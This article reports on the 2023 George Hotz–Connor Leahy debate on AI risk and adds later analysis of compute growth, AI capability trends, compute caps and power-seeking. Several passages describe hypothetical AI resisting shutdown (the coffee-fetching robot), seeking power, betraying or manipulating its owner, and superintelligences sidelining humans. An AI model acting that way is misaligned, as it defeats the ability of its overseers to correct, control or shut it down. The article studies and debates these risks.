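# George Hotz versus Connor Leahy on AI risk and decentralization (Machine Learning Street Talk, August 2023)

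## The debate and the two opening cases

On 3 August 2023 the programmer George Hotz and the AI safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy debated the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence for about 90 minutes on Machine Learning Street Talk, an online show about AI research. Tim Scarfe, one of its hosts, moderated. The show streamed the debate live and released it the next day as a podcast titled "Can We Develop Truly Beneficial AI?" Both men expected machines to become more intelligent than people and thought such machines would be dangerous. They disagreed about where the danger would come from, and so about the remedy. Hotz wanted AI spread so widely that nobody could use it to rule everyone else. Leahy wanted researchers to learn how to control such machines first, and wanted people to agree to give them time to do so.

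Scarfe offered each man ten minutes to open, but both used about six. He took no questions from the audience and promised to step in only if the debate got out of hand, and he hardly intervened. The hosts said they agreed with neither man. The loose format let the two pursue ideas freely, and they left a fair number of arguments unfinished.

The show's transcript is also unreliable. It is machine-made and full of misheard words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, appears as "Mary", and the transcript has "beer" where Hotz almost certainly says that the authorities have pounded fear into people. It also attributes some lines to the wrong speaker. For example, it has Leahy saying that he loves America and is happy to live there, a few sentences after he calls himself a German, so the line must be Hotz's. In at least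 one place, discussed below, a mishearing reverses a speaker's view.

### The speakers and their terms

Hotz came to AI from computer security. He first became known at 17 for finding a way to unlock the original iPhone, according to a conference biography from USENIX, a computing association. He later reverse-engineered Sony's PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him. From 2015 to 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *George Hotz*, he worked on comma.ai, his driving-automation company. His newer company, tiny corp, is the most relevant to the debate. It develops tinygrad, software meant to run neural networks (the kind of program behind modern AI) on any maker's chips. In 2023 it was also taking orders for the tinybox, a $15,000 computer that would plug into one wall socket and run LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter language model, at home.

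His reasons were political. In an interview that June (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*), he worried that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would become a monopoly and that a government would then nationalise it. The point of tiny corp was "to make sure power stays decentralized". He disliked renting computers in the cloud for the same reason, since somebody else can switch them off.

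Leahy had himself worked on open AI. In 2020 he helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out, at first half as a joke, to build something like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered only as a paid service. The group trained and released a series of smaller models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, along with 800 gigabytes of training text. About two years later, in Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 3*, Leahy explained that training a large model is expensive but experimenting on a finished one is cheap, so a group that paid for the training once could open the field to academics and safety researchers. He added that EleutherAI had never been committed to releasing everything, and that it would have held back a model with wholly unprecedented abilities. By the time of the debate he was running Conjecture, a company that works on making AI systems controllable.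 The move took him from EleutherAI's open way of working to a closed one, according to the biography in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023).

Much of the debate depends on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind, and a superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the human mind. Open-source AI is AI whose code and trained weights (the numbers a network learns) anyone can download, run and change. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run AI.

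Leahy mostly uses "alignment" in the usual technical sense of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users want. Hotz uses it to mean something closer to loyalty, which can hold or fail between any two parties, such as a man and his computer, a citizen and Google, or one half of humanity and the other. So when Hotz says that alignment does not worry him as a technical matter and Leahy says that it worries him more than anything, they are partly talking about different things.

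### Hotz's case: the chicken man

Scarfe introduced Leahy as the man who says that humanity is "super, super fucked". Hotz opened by agreeing with him, and Leahy replied, "Well, that was a short fight." Hotz did not dismiss doom, although the debate is commonly summarized that way. Two months earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman had asked him whether he shared the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who co-founded MIRI, that AI will almost surely kill everyone. Hotz answered yes, "but maybe for a different reason", then narrowed the claim, saying that AI would end what we now call society but the species would probably survive. In the same interview, he dismissed the idea of a machine rebelling against its maker of its own accord as "sci-fi B movie garbage". He thought the danger lay in people who have the machine and want to use it on other people.

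Hotz opened by comparing the progress of humans and computers. He argued that humans had barely changed between 1980 and 2020, using Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden as examples, while computers had changed in nearly every way from the Apple II to the current MacBook. At some point, therefore, machines would overtake humans. He expected this to happen gradually, with no threshold at which a machine suddenly becomes conscious or truly intelligent. He dismissed the objection that language models cannot really solve problems, because if the current model couldn't, he expected the next one would.

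Hotz argued that the total amount of intelligence in the world will rise, as will total energy use, and that nothing short of a catastrophe such as nuclear war or a meteor strike will reverse this. He thought politics might change the speed a little, but that people can control how the new power is distributed. "I am not afraid of superintelligence," he said, but he feared a single person or a small group having one when he did not.

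Hotz then gave the analogy of a chicken man, who owns a farm and rules its many chickens because he is more intelligent than they are. Size does not explain his power, since a cow man rules animals much bigger than himself. Hotz presented this as a standard argument on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, and said that he agreed with Yudkowsky on everything up to "nuke the data centers". Yudkowsky had written that spring that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In the LessWrong version of the analogy, the superior intelligence is the AI, but in Hotz's version it is whoever has been allowed to keep the AI. If a government restricts open-source models, or lets only trusted people have the compute, then those trusted people would rule Hotz as the chicken man rules his chickens.

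Hotz expected someone to object that nobody hands out nuclear weapons on this principle, and he called the comparison false. He argued that a bomb can only blow up, while intelligence might let people live forever or settle the galaxy and, more importantly, can be used for defence. He said that cryptography favours the defender, at least for now, and nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but nobody yet knows which side AI favours. He most feared manipulation through a flood of machine-made persuasion and fake voices, in which people could never tell who was human. The best protection he could think of was an AI of his own, in his room and on his side. "Google doesn't like me," he said, adding that OpenAI doesn't either but that he gets on with his own computer.

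This is what Hotz meant by calling alignment a political challenge. He said humanity is already "unaligned against each other" and that people mostly join forces to take advantage of others or to defend themselves. His example was America, which began as a group of people who built an army and declared themselves free. He thought one more mind with strange beliefs would add little to this conflict, but a few minds with godlike powers and no love for him would change everything. He had told Fridman that he could respect the view that nobody should have this technology, just as he could respect the view that nobody should have guns, but not the view that only the trusted authorities should have it.

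He called the world he wanted instead "individual sovereignty", after one of his blog posts. In it people could produce food, water, electricity and health care off the grid, so that nobody could starve or freeze them into obedience. He said a good balance is one in which nobody is invulnerable but it takes a whole crowd to bring one person down. He thought the present world was nowhere near that balance, with one dominant power, the United States, that taxes its citizens even when they live abroad, and he said he was thankful for China.

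Hotz's plan could fail even if most of this is true, because it depends on the AI acting in its owner's interests. In his opening, Hotz assumed without argument that owning the AI was enough to ensure this, and Leahy immediately challenged that assumption.

### Leahy's case: nobody gets to be the farmer

Leahy began by conceding that misuse of AGI would be horrible, and in one respect worse than an accident. People who worry about AI distinguish existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, from suffering risks, whose outcomes are worse than death. Leahy thought that suffering on that scale would almost certainly require a human who wanted it. He was more afraid of a sadist with a fully controllable superintelligence than of a paperclip maximizer, a machine in a well-known thought experiment that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world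 into them.

But he did not expect things to get that far, because the sadist's superintelligence would have to obey the sadist, and nobody knows how to build one that obeys anyone. Unless researchers solved some very hard technical problems, which he thought they were not on course to do, he expected superintelligences to fight or cooperate with one another and ignore people, rather than stay in boxes, each working for its human. "Humans just get cut out entirely," he said. He did not claim to know whether one machine would win or many would come to terms, but he claimed that humans would have no part in the settlement either way.

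The chicken farm parable supported Leahy's case as well as it had supported Hotz's. The farmer keeps chickens because they provide chicken breasts. That is already a poor prospect for the chickens, and it lasts only until the farmer finds a better source of food or no longer needs to eat. Horses did not do well once people stopped using them for transport. Read this way, the parable undermines Hotz's remedy as well as his complaint. Hotz wants many farmers instead of one and assumes that he can be among them. If all the farmers are machines, having more of them does little to help the chickens.

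At this point the transcript has Leahy say of the control problem, "I think it's unsolvable by any means." He must have said that he did not think so, because in the next sentence he tells Hotz that people like him could solve it if they worked on it for ten years. He adds that it is hard, that somebody has to do the work, and that there is a deadline. Six weeks earlier he had told Clearer Thinking that the problem was "solvable", and that if the best physicists gave up string theory for neural networks they might manage it in ten years or so. He explained there that the problem is hard because engineers grow a neural network by training it instead of writing it line by line, and afterwards nobody can tell from its billions of numbers why it gave a certain answer or what it will do in a situation it has not met. The correction matters because Leahy's whole programme depends on the problem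 being solvable. If control were impossible, buying time for research would be pointless, and the only options left would be a permanent ban or resignation.

His second point was about people, a subject on which he said he was for once the optimist. He found the amount of cooperation in the modern world astounding. Two adult male chimpanzees from rival bands are likely to attack each other on sight, while two men who have never met can share a room. He had just watched a video from an Eastern European parliament in which a large man screamed in a politician's face and nobody threw a punch. Two hundred years ago, he guessed, there would have been punches and probably gunshots. He took this to show that coordination is a technology, though he said it did not show that humans are good by nature. In his view, people invented institutions, norms and contracts as they invented engines, and can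 invent better ones, but they overlook how much of their lives depends on them.

Leahy rejected Hotz's choice between AI for everybody and AI for a trusted elite. He wanted a "Schelling point" (an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to) under which everyone would benefit from joining. He said that positive-sum games exist and are profitable, but are much easier to wreck than to build. This is a plausible enough account of how societies got richer and calmer, but it was still thin as a plan for AI. In his opening, Leahy named no institution and didn't say what would happen to a party that refused to join.

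### Somalia, America and the tiger in the zoo

Hotz took up the second point first. He said he had moved to Berkeley in 2014 and gone to MIRI's office, saying he was there to join the cult. He came away convinced that the people around MIRI and LessWrong had a very poor understanding of practical politics, and he saw Leahy's chimpanzee example as evidence of this. A chimp that meets a rival in the woods has some chance of winning, he argued, whereas he would have none against the FBI. In his view, modern people don't fight because overwhelming force has terrified them and propaganda has stopped them from even thinking of throwing a punch. He granted that force can produce coordination. A singleton, meaning a single AI that no rival can check, could make everyone cower and cooperate forever, much as one man with a gun can organise ten without.

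Leahy responded by asking who is less afraid, the median person in the United States or the median person in Somalia. Hotz said the American. Leahy found that strange, since Somalia had no government and hence much less tyranny. (Somalia has in fact had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012, though it controls only part of the country.) Hotz replied that he was not measuring fear. "In Somalia, you have a chance," he said. "In America, you do not." He would rather worry about a neighbour with a rocket launcher than live under a government that nobody could resist.

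The concession weakened Hotz's argument more than either man acknowledged. A few minutes earlier he had said that terror keeps the peace in America, and now he agreed that Americans are the less frightened people. He could answer that the fear is so ingrained that nobody feels it, and his remark about punches that nobody even thinks of throwing suggests this. But a fear that nobody feels is hard to distinguish from the habit of cooperation that Leahy used to explain the peace.

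Asked why, then, he didn't live in Somalia, Hotz compared himself to a tiger offered a choice between a comfortable pen with chopped meat every day and a life of hunting in which it may starve. The tiger takes the pen, he said, and would need to be very strong to refuse. "I'm not that strong." Leahy said he was confused, since he would simply move to a country he thought better. Hotz replied that the tiger in the zoo has given up its nature without noticing. The most comfortable country of all, he said, would wirehead its citizens, stimulating the brain's reward centres directly so that they feel happy and safe whatever happens. Perhaps nobody would choose that outright, he argued, but a series of small comforts leads there.

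Hotz also had a more practical reason for staying in America. If both countries were going to remain as they were forever, he might pick Somalia, but he hoped to escape, and America was the better place to do it from. He said that if he had an AGI in his closet, he would have it build him a spaceship, then leave at close to the speed of light and put up a shield behind him to block all communication. Leahy accepted this as a good reason and said he would miss him.

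Leahy then changed the story. Suppose some of the tigers are tired of the wild and suggest to the rest that they build a zoo together. Would that be all right? "Sure," said Hotz, "but that's not where Zoos come from." Leahy agreed. He said he was German and had living relatives who could tell stories about rule by fear, and he knew that many good things had come about as side effects of bad or indifferent ones. Democracy, he said, had served France in the First World War because it raised large armies, and nobody designed capitalism to produce video games. He claimed only that a voluntary zoo is possible and that people have built parts of one, which could be true even if Hotz was right about where zoos come from.

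Leahy saw the tiger's wildness as an aesthetic, a preference about what the world should contain, and wanted a system in which everyone trades for the aesthetics they care about. He was happy for people to split into separate worlds with their own values if they preferred, and he later said that the right to leave was what he most wanted from any country. Hotz's better objection was that people might not be able to leave such a system. He cited what the transcript calls the "innovator manifesto", almost certainly the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who held that industrial society destroys freedom. Hotz said you can buy any aesthetic you like except one that conflicts with the system. When the tiger came up again half an hour later, he asked whether an animal raised on chum could return to the wilderness. He expected a large majority of humanity to end up wireheaded. Leahy said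 he expected that too, though not of everyone, since many people care about things beyond their own sensations and some want struggle and heroism to exist.

Leahy asked why people have any free time if the system takes everything. Hotz called America "kinda communist" and said rulers allow free time to keep people quiet. Leahy thought the reason was surplus energy. A creature that must use every joule it has to find the next one has no leisure, but civilisation produces a surplus that people can use for other things. Hotz admitted that he was taking an extreme position and that governments do solve some problems in ways that leave everyone better off. But he doubted that the surplus was safe. He said that if another country took competition seriously, and had four hundred men working around the clock on a building site where America has six, with two of those at lunch, the country with the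 free time would lose the war and would deserve to lose it.

Leahy pointed to American naval power, but he credited the United States with 37 aircraft carriers when it had eleven. He said a true hegemon can be lazy, look foolish and still win. Hotz replied that swarms of drones might decide the next war, and that China could build far more of them. Leahy called that completely plausible and said he was no expert. This was Hotz's most serious argument against coordination in the first half hour, and Leahy did not rebut it. Holding back by agreement uses up surplus resources, and people can keep doing it only while no rival uses its own surplus to gain an advantage over them.

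After half an hour, they had hardly mentioned computers since their opening statements. A viewer complained that someone had turned up the temperature on the language model, the setting that makes its output more random, and the conversation returned to AI. Hotz went back to Leahy's first point and asked whether he expected a hard takeoff, a leap from human-level AI to something far stronger within days or weeks.

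## How fast AI could advance, and whether it would serve its owner

Leahy answered that he didn't know, but couldn't rule it out. Hotz could not see how it would happen. Leahy agreed that it was unlikely, but he could imagine it happening through a software discovery. There might be an algorithm so much more efficient than any in use that a mobile phone would have enough compute for human-level intelligence. If people had overlooked it, an early AGI might find it, and every existing chip would suddenly be able to do vastly more.

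Hotz accepted this as the most plausible version of the story but did not believe it. He had learned from running a company that discovery is the quick part. That summer a Korean team had claimed to have made a room-temperature superconductor from lead and copper, and Hotz said that even a real one would take ten years to produce at scale. This is a weak reply to Leahy, because an algorithm doesn't have to be manufactured. Hotz's better argument was that software and hardware have improved at similar speeds, as the history of factoring algorithms suggests, so he would be shocked if a millionfold improvement were still undiscovered.

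Leahy mainly expected what he called a soft takeoff, though he suspected Hotz might call it hard. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same structure, yet only humans went to the Moon. Leahy could imagine a modest increase in scale producing a similar jump in AI's abilities, and Hotz agreed.

The dispute resumed half an hour later, when Leahy supposed that he and Hotz had discovered a powerful algorithm in their basements. Hotz said he could believe in a tenfold advantage but not a millionfold one, and that a tenfold advantage would not shift the balance of power much. Leahy replied that if the gain let one tinybox run a system as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, someone who bought a thousand boxes would have a thousand von Neumanns. If those systems then made themselves ten times more efficient, the buyer would have the equivalent of ten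 thousand.

At the tinybox's 2023 price, a thousand of them would cost $15 million, which many companies could afford. So Leahy's case for an enormous advantage doesn't need the miraculous algorithm that Hotz rejected. But most of his ten thousand comes from buying hardware, which takes time, and competitors can buy it too. A thousand copies of one genius would also be more like a very good research institute working around the clock than a single mind a thousand times better than the original.

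### Hotz's zettaflop arithmetic

Hotz said during the debate that he often calculated when computers would have more compute than humanity. He published one such calculation as geohot on 16 August 2023, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He estimated that the world's machines had 2 zettaflops in total (a zettaflop is 10²¹ operations a second) and that humans had 160,000, or 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second) per brain. Humans therefore had 80,000 times as much compute, and machines would need a little over 16 doublings to catch up. He estimated that the world made about 0.5 zettaflops of new compute a year, so he allowed four years for each doubling, or about 65 years in total. He concluded that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable".

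This is too long even on Hotz's own figures. Adding 0.5 to 2 is growth of 25% a year, and if that percentage holds, as he assumed, the total doubles in about three years. The growth that followed shortens the estimate much more. In November 2026, *Data Insights*, a series from the AI research group Epoch AI, reported that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI's January estimate was an average of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The table applies each rate to Hotz's 80,000-to-one gap, starting in August 2023.

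| Growth of machine compute | Doubling time | Time to close the gap | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's four-year doubling | 48 months | 65 years | 2088 |
| Hotz's figures, compounded at 25% a year | 37 months | 51 years | 2074 |
| Epoch AI, latest year (2.6 times) | 9 months | 12 years | 2035 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2022 (3.3 times) | 7 months | 9 years | 2033 |

The comparison is rough, because Hotz counted every machine and Epoch counts only specialised AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the figures cover the five largest designers, use the chips' rated speeds and do not subtract retired chips. But the total supports the faster rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's stock was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. An H100 performs about 2 petaflops in the low-precision arithmetic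 Epoch uses, so the stock came to about 30 zettaflops around the start of 2026. Hotz's four-year doubling would have produced 3 zettaflops. If the stock grows from 30 zettaflops by a factor of 2.6 a year, the machines still catch up at about the end of 2034.

They may not keep that pace. Epoch AI found that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Electricity is a harder limit, because the 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, and 5,000 times as many at the same efficiency would need roughly fifteen times the electricity the world now generates.

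Hotz also left out several things that could shorten the wait. Nobody knows how much computation the brain performs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, which is a twentieth of Hotz's figure. Using it takes about three years off the faster estimates. Software also improves. Epoch AI estimated that the amount of work AI agents could do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold, while raw capacity grew 2.6-fold.

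The biggest omission in Hotz's calculation is that machines don't have to match all of humanity to be dangerous. Leahy's scenario needs only a thousand AIs as intelligent as John von Neumann. At Hotz's estimate of 20 petaflops per brain, they would need 0.02 zettaflops, or 1% of the compute he thought the world already had in 2023. His calculation shows how long machines might take to exceed humanity's combined brainpower, but it can't show that a takeoff would be slow.

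### The pace since 2023

A more direct measure is the work that AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the best models' horizon was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

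That is hard to call slow, although "predictable" has held up better. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after its predecessor reached five (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She noted that the uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. The trend seems fairly reliable even where the individual estimates aren't. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons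 themselves by a factor of 2.3.

But these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and much real work doesn't. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. So a model that can do a day's work by METR's measure may only manage much shorter tasks in an office.

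A takeoff would require AI to speed up AI research itself, and there is now some evidence of that. METR studied the effect at Anthropic and found, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Hotz has so far been right to doubt a leap within days, since a doubling of speed falls far short of one and no millionfold algorithmic improvement has appeared. But he was wrong to expect the world's compute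 to double only every four years.

### The MuZero condition

Neither man was afraid of GPT-4. Hotz said that language models didn't scare him because they learn from human writing, and that a machine which takes in the whole internet and repeats it "mushed around a little bit" resembles a human. He would be more worried by a system as good as GPT-4 that had learned the way MuZero did. MuZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess, Go and other games by playing them, without human examples or being told the rules. Leahy agreed, but he described a different system, a MuZero apparently "bootstrapped off GPT-4" (the transcript reads "boots drafted off GPU for"). If people got that far, one of them said, "let's stop". The transcript credits this to Hotz, but it changes speaker in the middle of Leahy's sentence, so the remark may be Leahy's.

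The difference matters because developers have since built something close to what Leahy described. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a language model already trained on trillions of words of text and trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding success without giving it examples of reasoning to copy. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics or programming problem, a program marked them by fixed rules, and training made the better answers more likely. The model learned to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

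R1-Zero still needed people to supply the problems. Later that year, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) removed this dependence by having a model invent programming tasks, solve them and learn from the results of running the code. This is close to self-play, but it too began with a model trained on human text, and neither system searches through possible futures as MuZero does. These systems therefore largely meet Leahy's test but fail Hotz's, which required learning without human data. They also learn best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, whereas MuZero's games always had a score.

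### The cap and the pause

Leahy had proposed on the *Bankless* podcast that governments should temporarily cap the compute anyone may use in a single training run. Hotz surprised Leahy by partly agreeing. He thought that training could become very dangerous at some scale, but that a limit anywhere near GPT-3 or GPT-4 was "way way way too low". He compared models of that size to fast freelancers, or at worst a few von Neumanns. He said he would start to worry when somebody could use as much compute in 24 hours as human brains had used in all of human history.

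Leahy's main reason for a pause, which he called boring, was that all of humanity may be at stake, so people should stop for a few years until they have a better theory of how intelligence grows with scale, or a breakthrough in alignment. His more speculative reason was that a better design than GPT-4, which he called about the dumbest possible way to build an AI, might become dangerous on the same compute. He argued that humans today have much the same brains as humans 10,000 years ago but can build far deadlier weapons, because people have discovered better ways of thinking and passed them on. A machine that never got tired or bored might outdo humanity with a smaller brain than a human's but a far better scientific method. Hotz doubted that humans were so inefficient. He thought a child trained on nothing but chess from birth might beat the chess computers, and that bad methods made people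 ten times less efficient, not a million times.

Leahy's speculation that a clever enough design could be dangerous on GPT-3's compute also weakens his own proposal to cap compute. If he is right, such a design could be dangerous under almost any cap that governments would accept, and a cap would help only until someone found the design.

Hotz replied that Leahy was treating the world without AI as safe. Thousands of nuclear weapons are already aimed at cities, he said, and waiting has risks of its own. He compared this with his driving devices: people object if one causes an accident, even when five would have happened without it. The transcript has him say that pausing "actually prevents more risk", but he must have said "presents", because he had just called a pause worse. The car analogy is of limited help because a driving device makes people safer by replacing some of their dangerous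 driving, and Hotz gave no reason to think that faster AI would replace any missiles. His main fear was that a government would get sole control of AGI during the pause. Leahy said that he did not think the present risk was zero, and that stopping AI immediately would still leave the world in a bad situation.

Governments have since put compute thresholds into law, but to trigger duties rather than to forbid training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. This threshold is about half the compute that outsiders estimate GPT-4 took, so it falls in the range that Hotz thought absurdly low for a cap. California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest developers above it to publish their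 safety plans.

Much later, Leahy made a simpler argument for pausing. He told Hotz that if Hotz was wrong and alignment was hard, a pause would be good. Whether to pause then depended on whether people could control the machines at all.

### Alignment and exploitability

Hotz had already complained that Google's filter could not keep up with his spam and said that he needed a smart AI of his own to watch out for him. He said alignment was not a hard problem because if you own the computer and develop the software, "the AI is aligned with you".

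Leahy asked whether Hotz, if given LLaMA 65B, a computer, funding and time, could make an equally good model that was completely immune to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore the limits its makers have set, and no developer has yet shown that a widely used model is immune to all of them. Hotz said he could not. Leahy asked why not, if the model was aligned, since his own values included not getting jailbroken.

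Hotz answered that Leahy was talking about exploitability, which he considered strictly separate from alignment. When he wants something from a person, he asks separately whether they want to do it and whether they can. He argued that a chess program that loses isn't disloyal, because it can truthfully say it didn't want to lose. He said he could build an aligned system but not an unexploitable one, and certainly not one that could withstand a more powerful intelligence.

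Leahy called the distinction between a lack of skill and the wrong aims important, but said the two are hard to separate in practice because either can cause a failure. He asked why he couldn't build AIs that target Hotz's AI. Hotz admitted that his AI would not be immune, and said a weaker intelligence can never hold out against a stronger one.

In his opening statement, Hotz planned for the AI in his room to protect him from manipulation by powerful organisations. This plan has a serious problem, because those organisations will usually have more compute than he does. If the stronger intelligence always wins, his AI can be perfectly loyal and still end up working for somebody else. Hotz answered that many rival AIs would check one another, so his safety no longer depended on owning one.

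Hotz also used "alignment" in two ways. Ten minutes after calling it easy for anyone who owns the machine, he said, "I just fundamentally do not believe in the existence of AI alignment at all". This time he meant the general project of giving a machine the right values. He asked whose values those would be, and whether the machine should follow what people say or what they mean. Leahy offered Yudkowsky's definition, that alignment is whatever makes it a good idea to turn on a superintelligence. Hotz objected that this was like defining democracy as the good thing. His two views are compatible, since a personal assistant could be easy to keep on your side even if "human values" are too vague to program. But his view about assistants concerns machines weaker than their owners, and Leahy was worried about stronger ones.

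### Pawns, queens and friends

Leahy offered to drop the word and instead predicted that powerful optimizers (systems that are very good at finding ways to reach a goal) will seek power by default. Hotz disagreed at first. He said humans want power because their ancestors spent billions of years in a fight to the death, and that a machine with a different history would want it only if someone gave it that goal.

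Leahy replied that a strong chess program will turn a pawn into a queen even though nobody told it to collect queens. Its goal is to win, and a queen can do everything a pawn can do and more. Likewise, most goals are easier to reach if you are alive and have energy, resources and intelligence. Leahy had given a similar example on the Open Source Initiative podcast, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee has no will to live but still stops its owner from pressing the off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

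*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) gives a mathematical version of this argument for idealized agents that always choose the best action for their goal. Suppose that going left leads to one final outcome and going right lets the agent choose between two others. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, going right is best two times out of three. The paper proves that, in environments with this kind of symmetry, keeping options open is best for most goals, and being shut down usually closes options off. It also acknowledges that trained systems are rarely optimal, so the theorem doesn't show that real AIs will behave this way.

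In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) concluded that such reasoning gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to make choices that leave it more choices later, and to keep its desires as they are, but found no general tendency to gather resources or improve itself. This is consistent with Leahy's example of the queen, but doesn't support his whole list. Developers also don't choose an AI's goals at random, so the real likelihood of power-seeking depends on what training produces.

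Hotz nevertheless made a large concession when he said, "I think power seeking is inevitable in an optimizer." He didn't expect it to emerge from GPT, but he expected people to build the kind of algorithm that would produce it. The concession is more significant now that developers train their best language models by reinforcement learning. He still thought a power-seeker would fail if everyone around it were equally clever, just as other people had always thwarted Hotz himself.

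Leahy asked why, in that case, Hotz's own AI wouldn't manipulate him. Hotz said he couldn't stop it if it decided to betray him, but that he would treat it as a friend. He promised to free his future AIs and lobby for their rights, so that they would have no reason to kill him. He thought people who kept an AI in a box would make it hate them. Leahy pointed out that just keeping Hotz alive would hold the AI back, since he needs food and space. Hotz said, "I can fend for myself, and the day I can't fend for myself ..." Leahy admired the consistency but expected an AI to be indifferent to kindness unless somebody had worked out how to make it care. He said he would congratulate Hotz on solving the problem if Hotz could explain how to do that.

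Hotz's plan to be nice to AI fits badly with his earlier claim that machines lack the human hunger for power because they did not evolve as humans did. By that reasoning, they should also lack gratitude and resentment. He could answer that language models pick up such habits from human writing, which is partly true. But then training matters most, and being nice to the model afterwards may count for little.

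Experiments from 2026 support Leahy's view that this is a technical problem, although they are more encouraging than he was. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes training older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, a very different situation from giving advice. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate audits. Good behaviour can therefore spread beyond the training examples, but a developer who looks only at the test score may be misled. *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Jack Lindsey wrote in December for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training "often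 generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic owns Claude, develops its software and runs it on computers it controls, the conditions Hotz thought would make an AI loyal.

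## Whether many competing AIs would prevent domination

Hotz's fallback argument did not require any AI to be loyal. He argued that if a great many AIs exist and none is much stronger than the rest, they will keep one another in check, even though each is a little untrustworthy.

### Inconsistent, not bad

Hotz started from the claim that nobody can keep a stronger intelligence in a box, which had just damaged his plan for a personal AI. He saw only two ways forward. One was Kaczynski's, to blow up the technology and live in the woods, which he called philosophically okay. The other was something like effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible, though he later said he was not one of them. He thought a single superintelligence could be bad, but he expected many competing ones to produce something like today's society at a higher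 level of power.

Leahy asked why the AIs wouldn't all be bad. The two agreed that humans are too inconsistent to count as good, since the right situation can make anyone do something terrible, and Hotz said the same of LLaMA. His argument only required that the AIs not be uniformly bad. "Inconsistent is fine," he said, as long as there were many of them pulling society in every direction. He argued that they would have to agree before they could turn everyone into paperclips, and that if the liberals decided to do it, the conservatives would strongly oppose it.

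Near the end of the debate, Hotz granted that optimizers seek power but argued that equally powerful AIs would keep each other in check. He said that an AI a hundred times smarter than anyone else would take over Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and all its chips, but that it would get nothing if Azure had an equally powerful AI checking its defences.

Leahy replied that the AIs would not need to conspire, because each would do "some random bullshit" that did not include humans. Hotz never really answered this. Rivals that could never agree on a plan can still do the same damage as a side effect of competing, just as fishing fleets can empty a sea that none of them wants empty. Liberals and conservatives would both oppose killing people because they are people themselves, but AIs competing for land and electricity have no such shared interest. An AI that leaves some of those resources for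 humans also has less to compete with.

Mowshowitz made a similar argument in August 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He thought that even if every superintelligence did what its owner meant, competition would make people hand over more and more decisions until humans could no longer compete. He said all the options "sound terrifying," including a single controlling power, which would avoid this competition only by letting a particular group decide for everyone.

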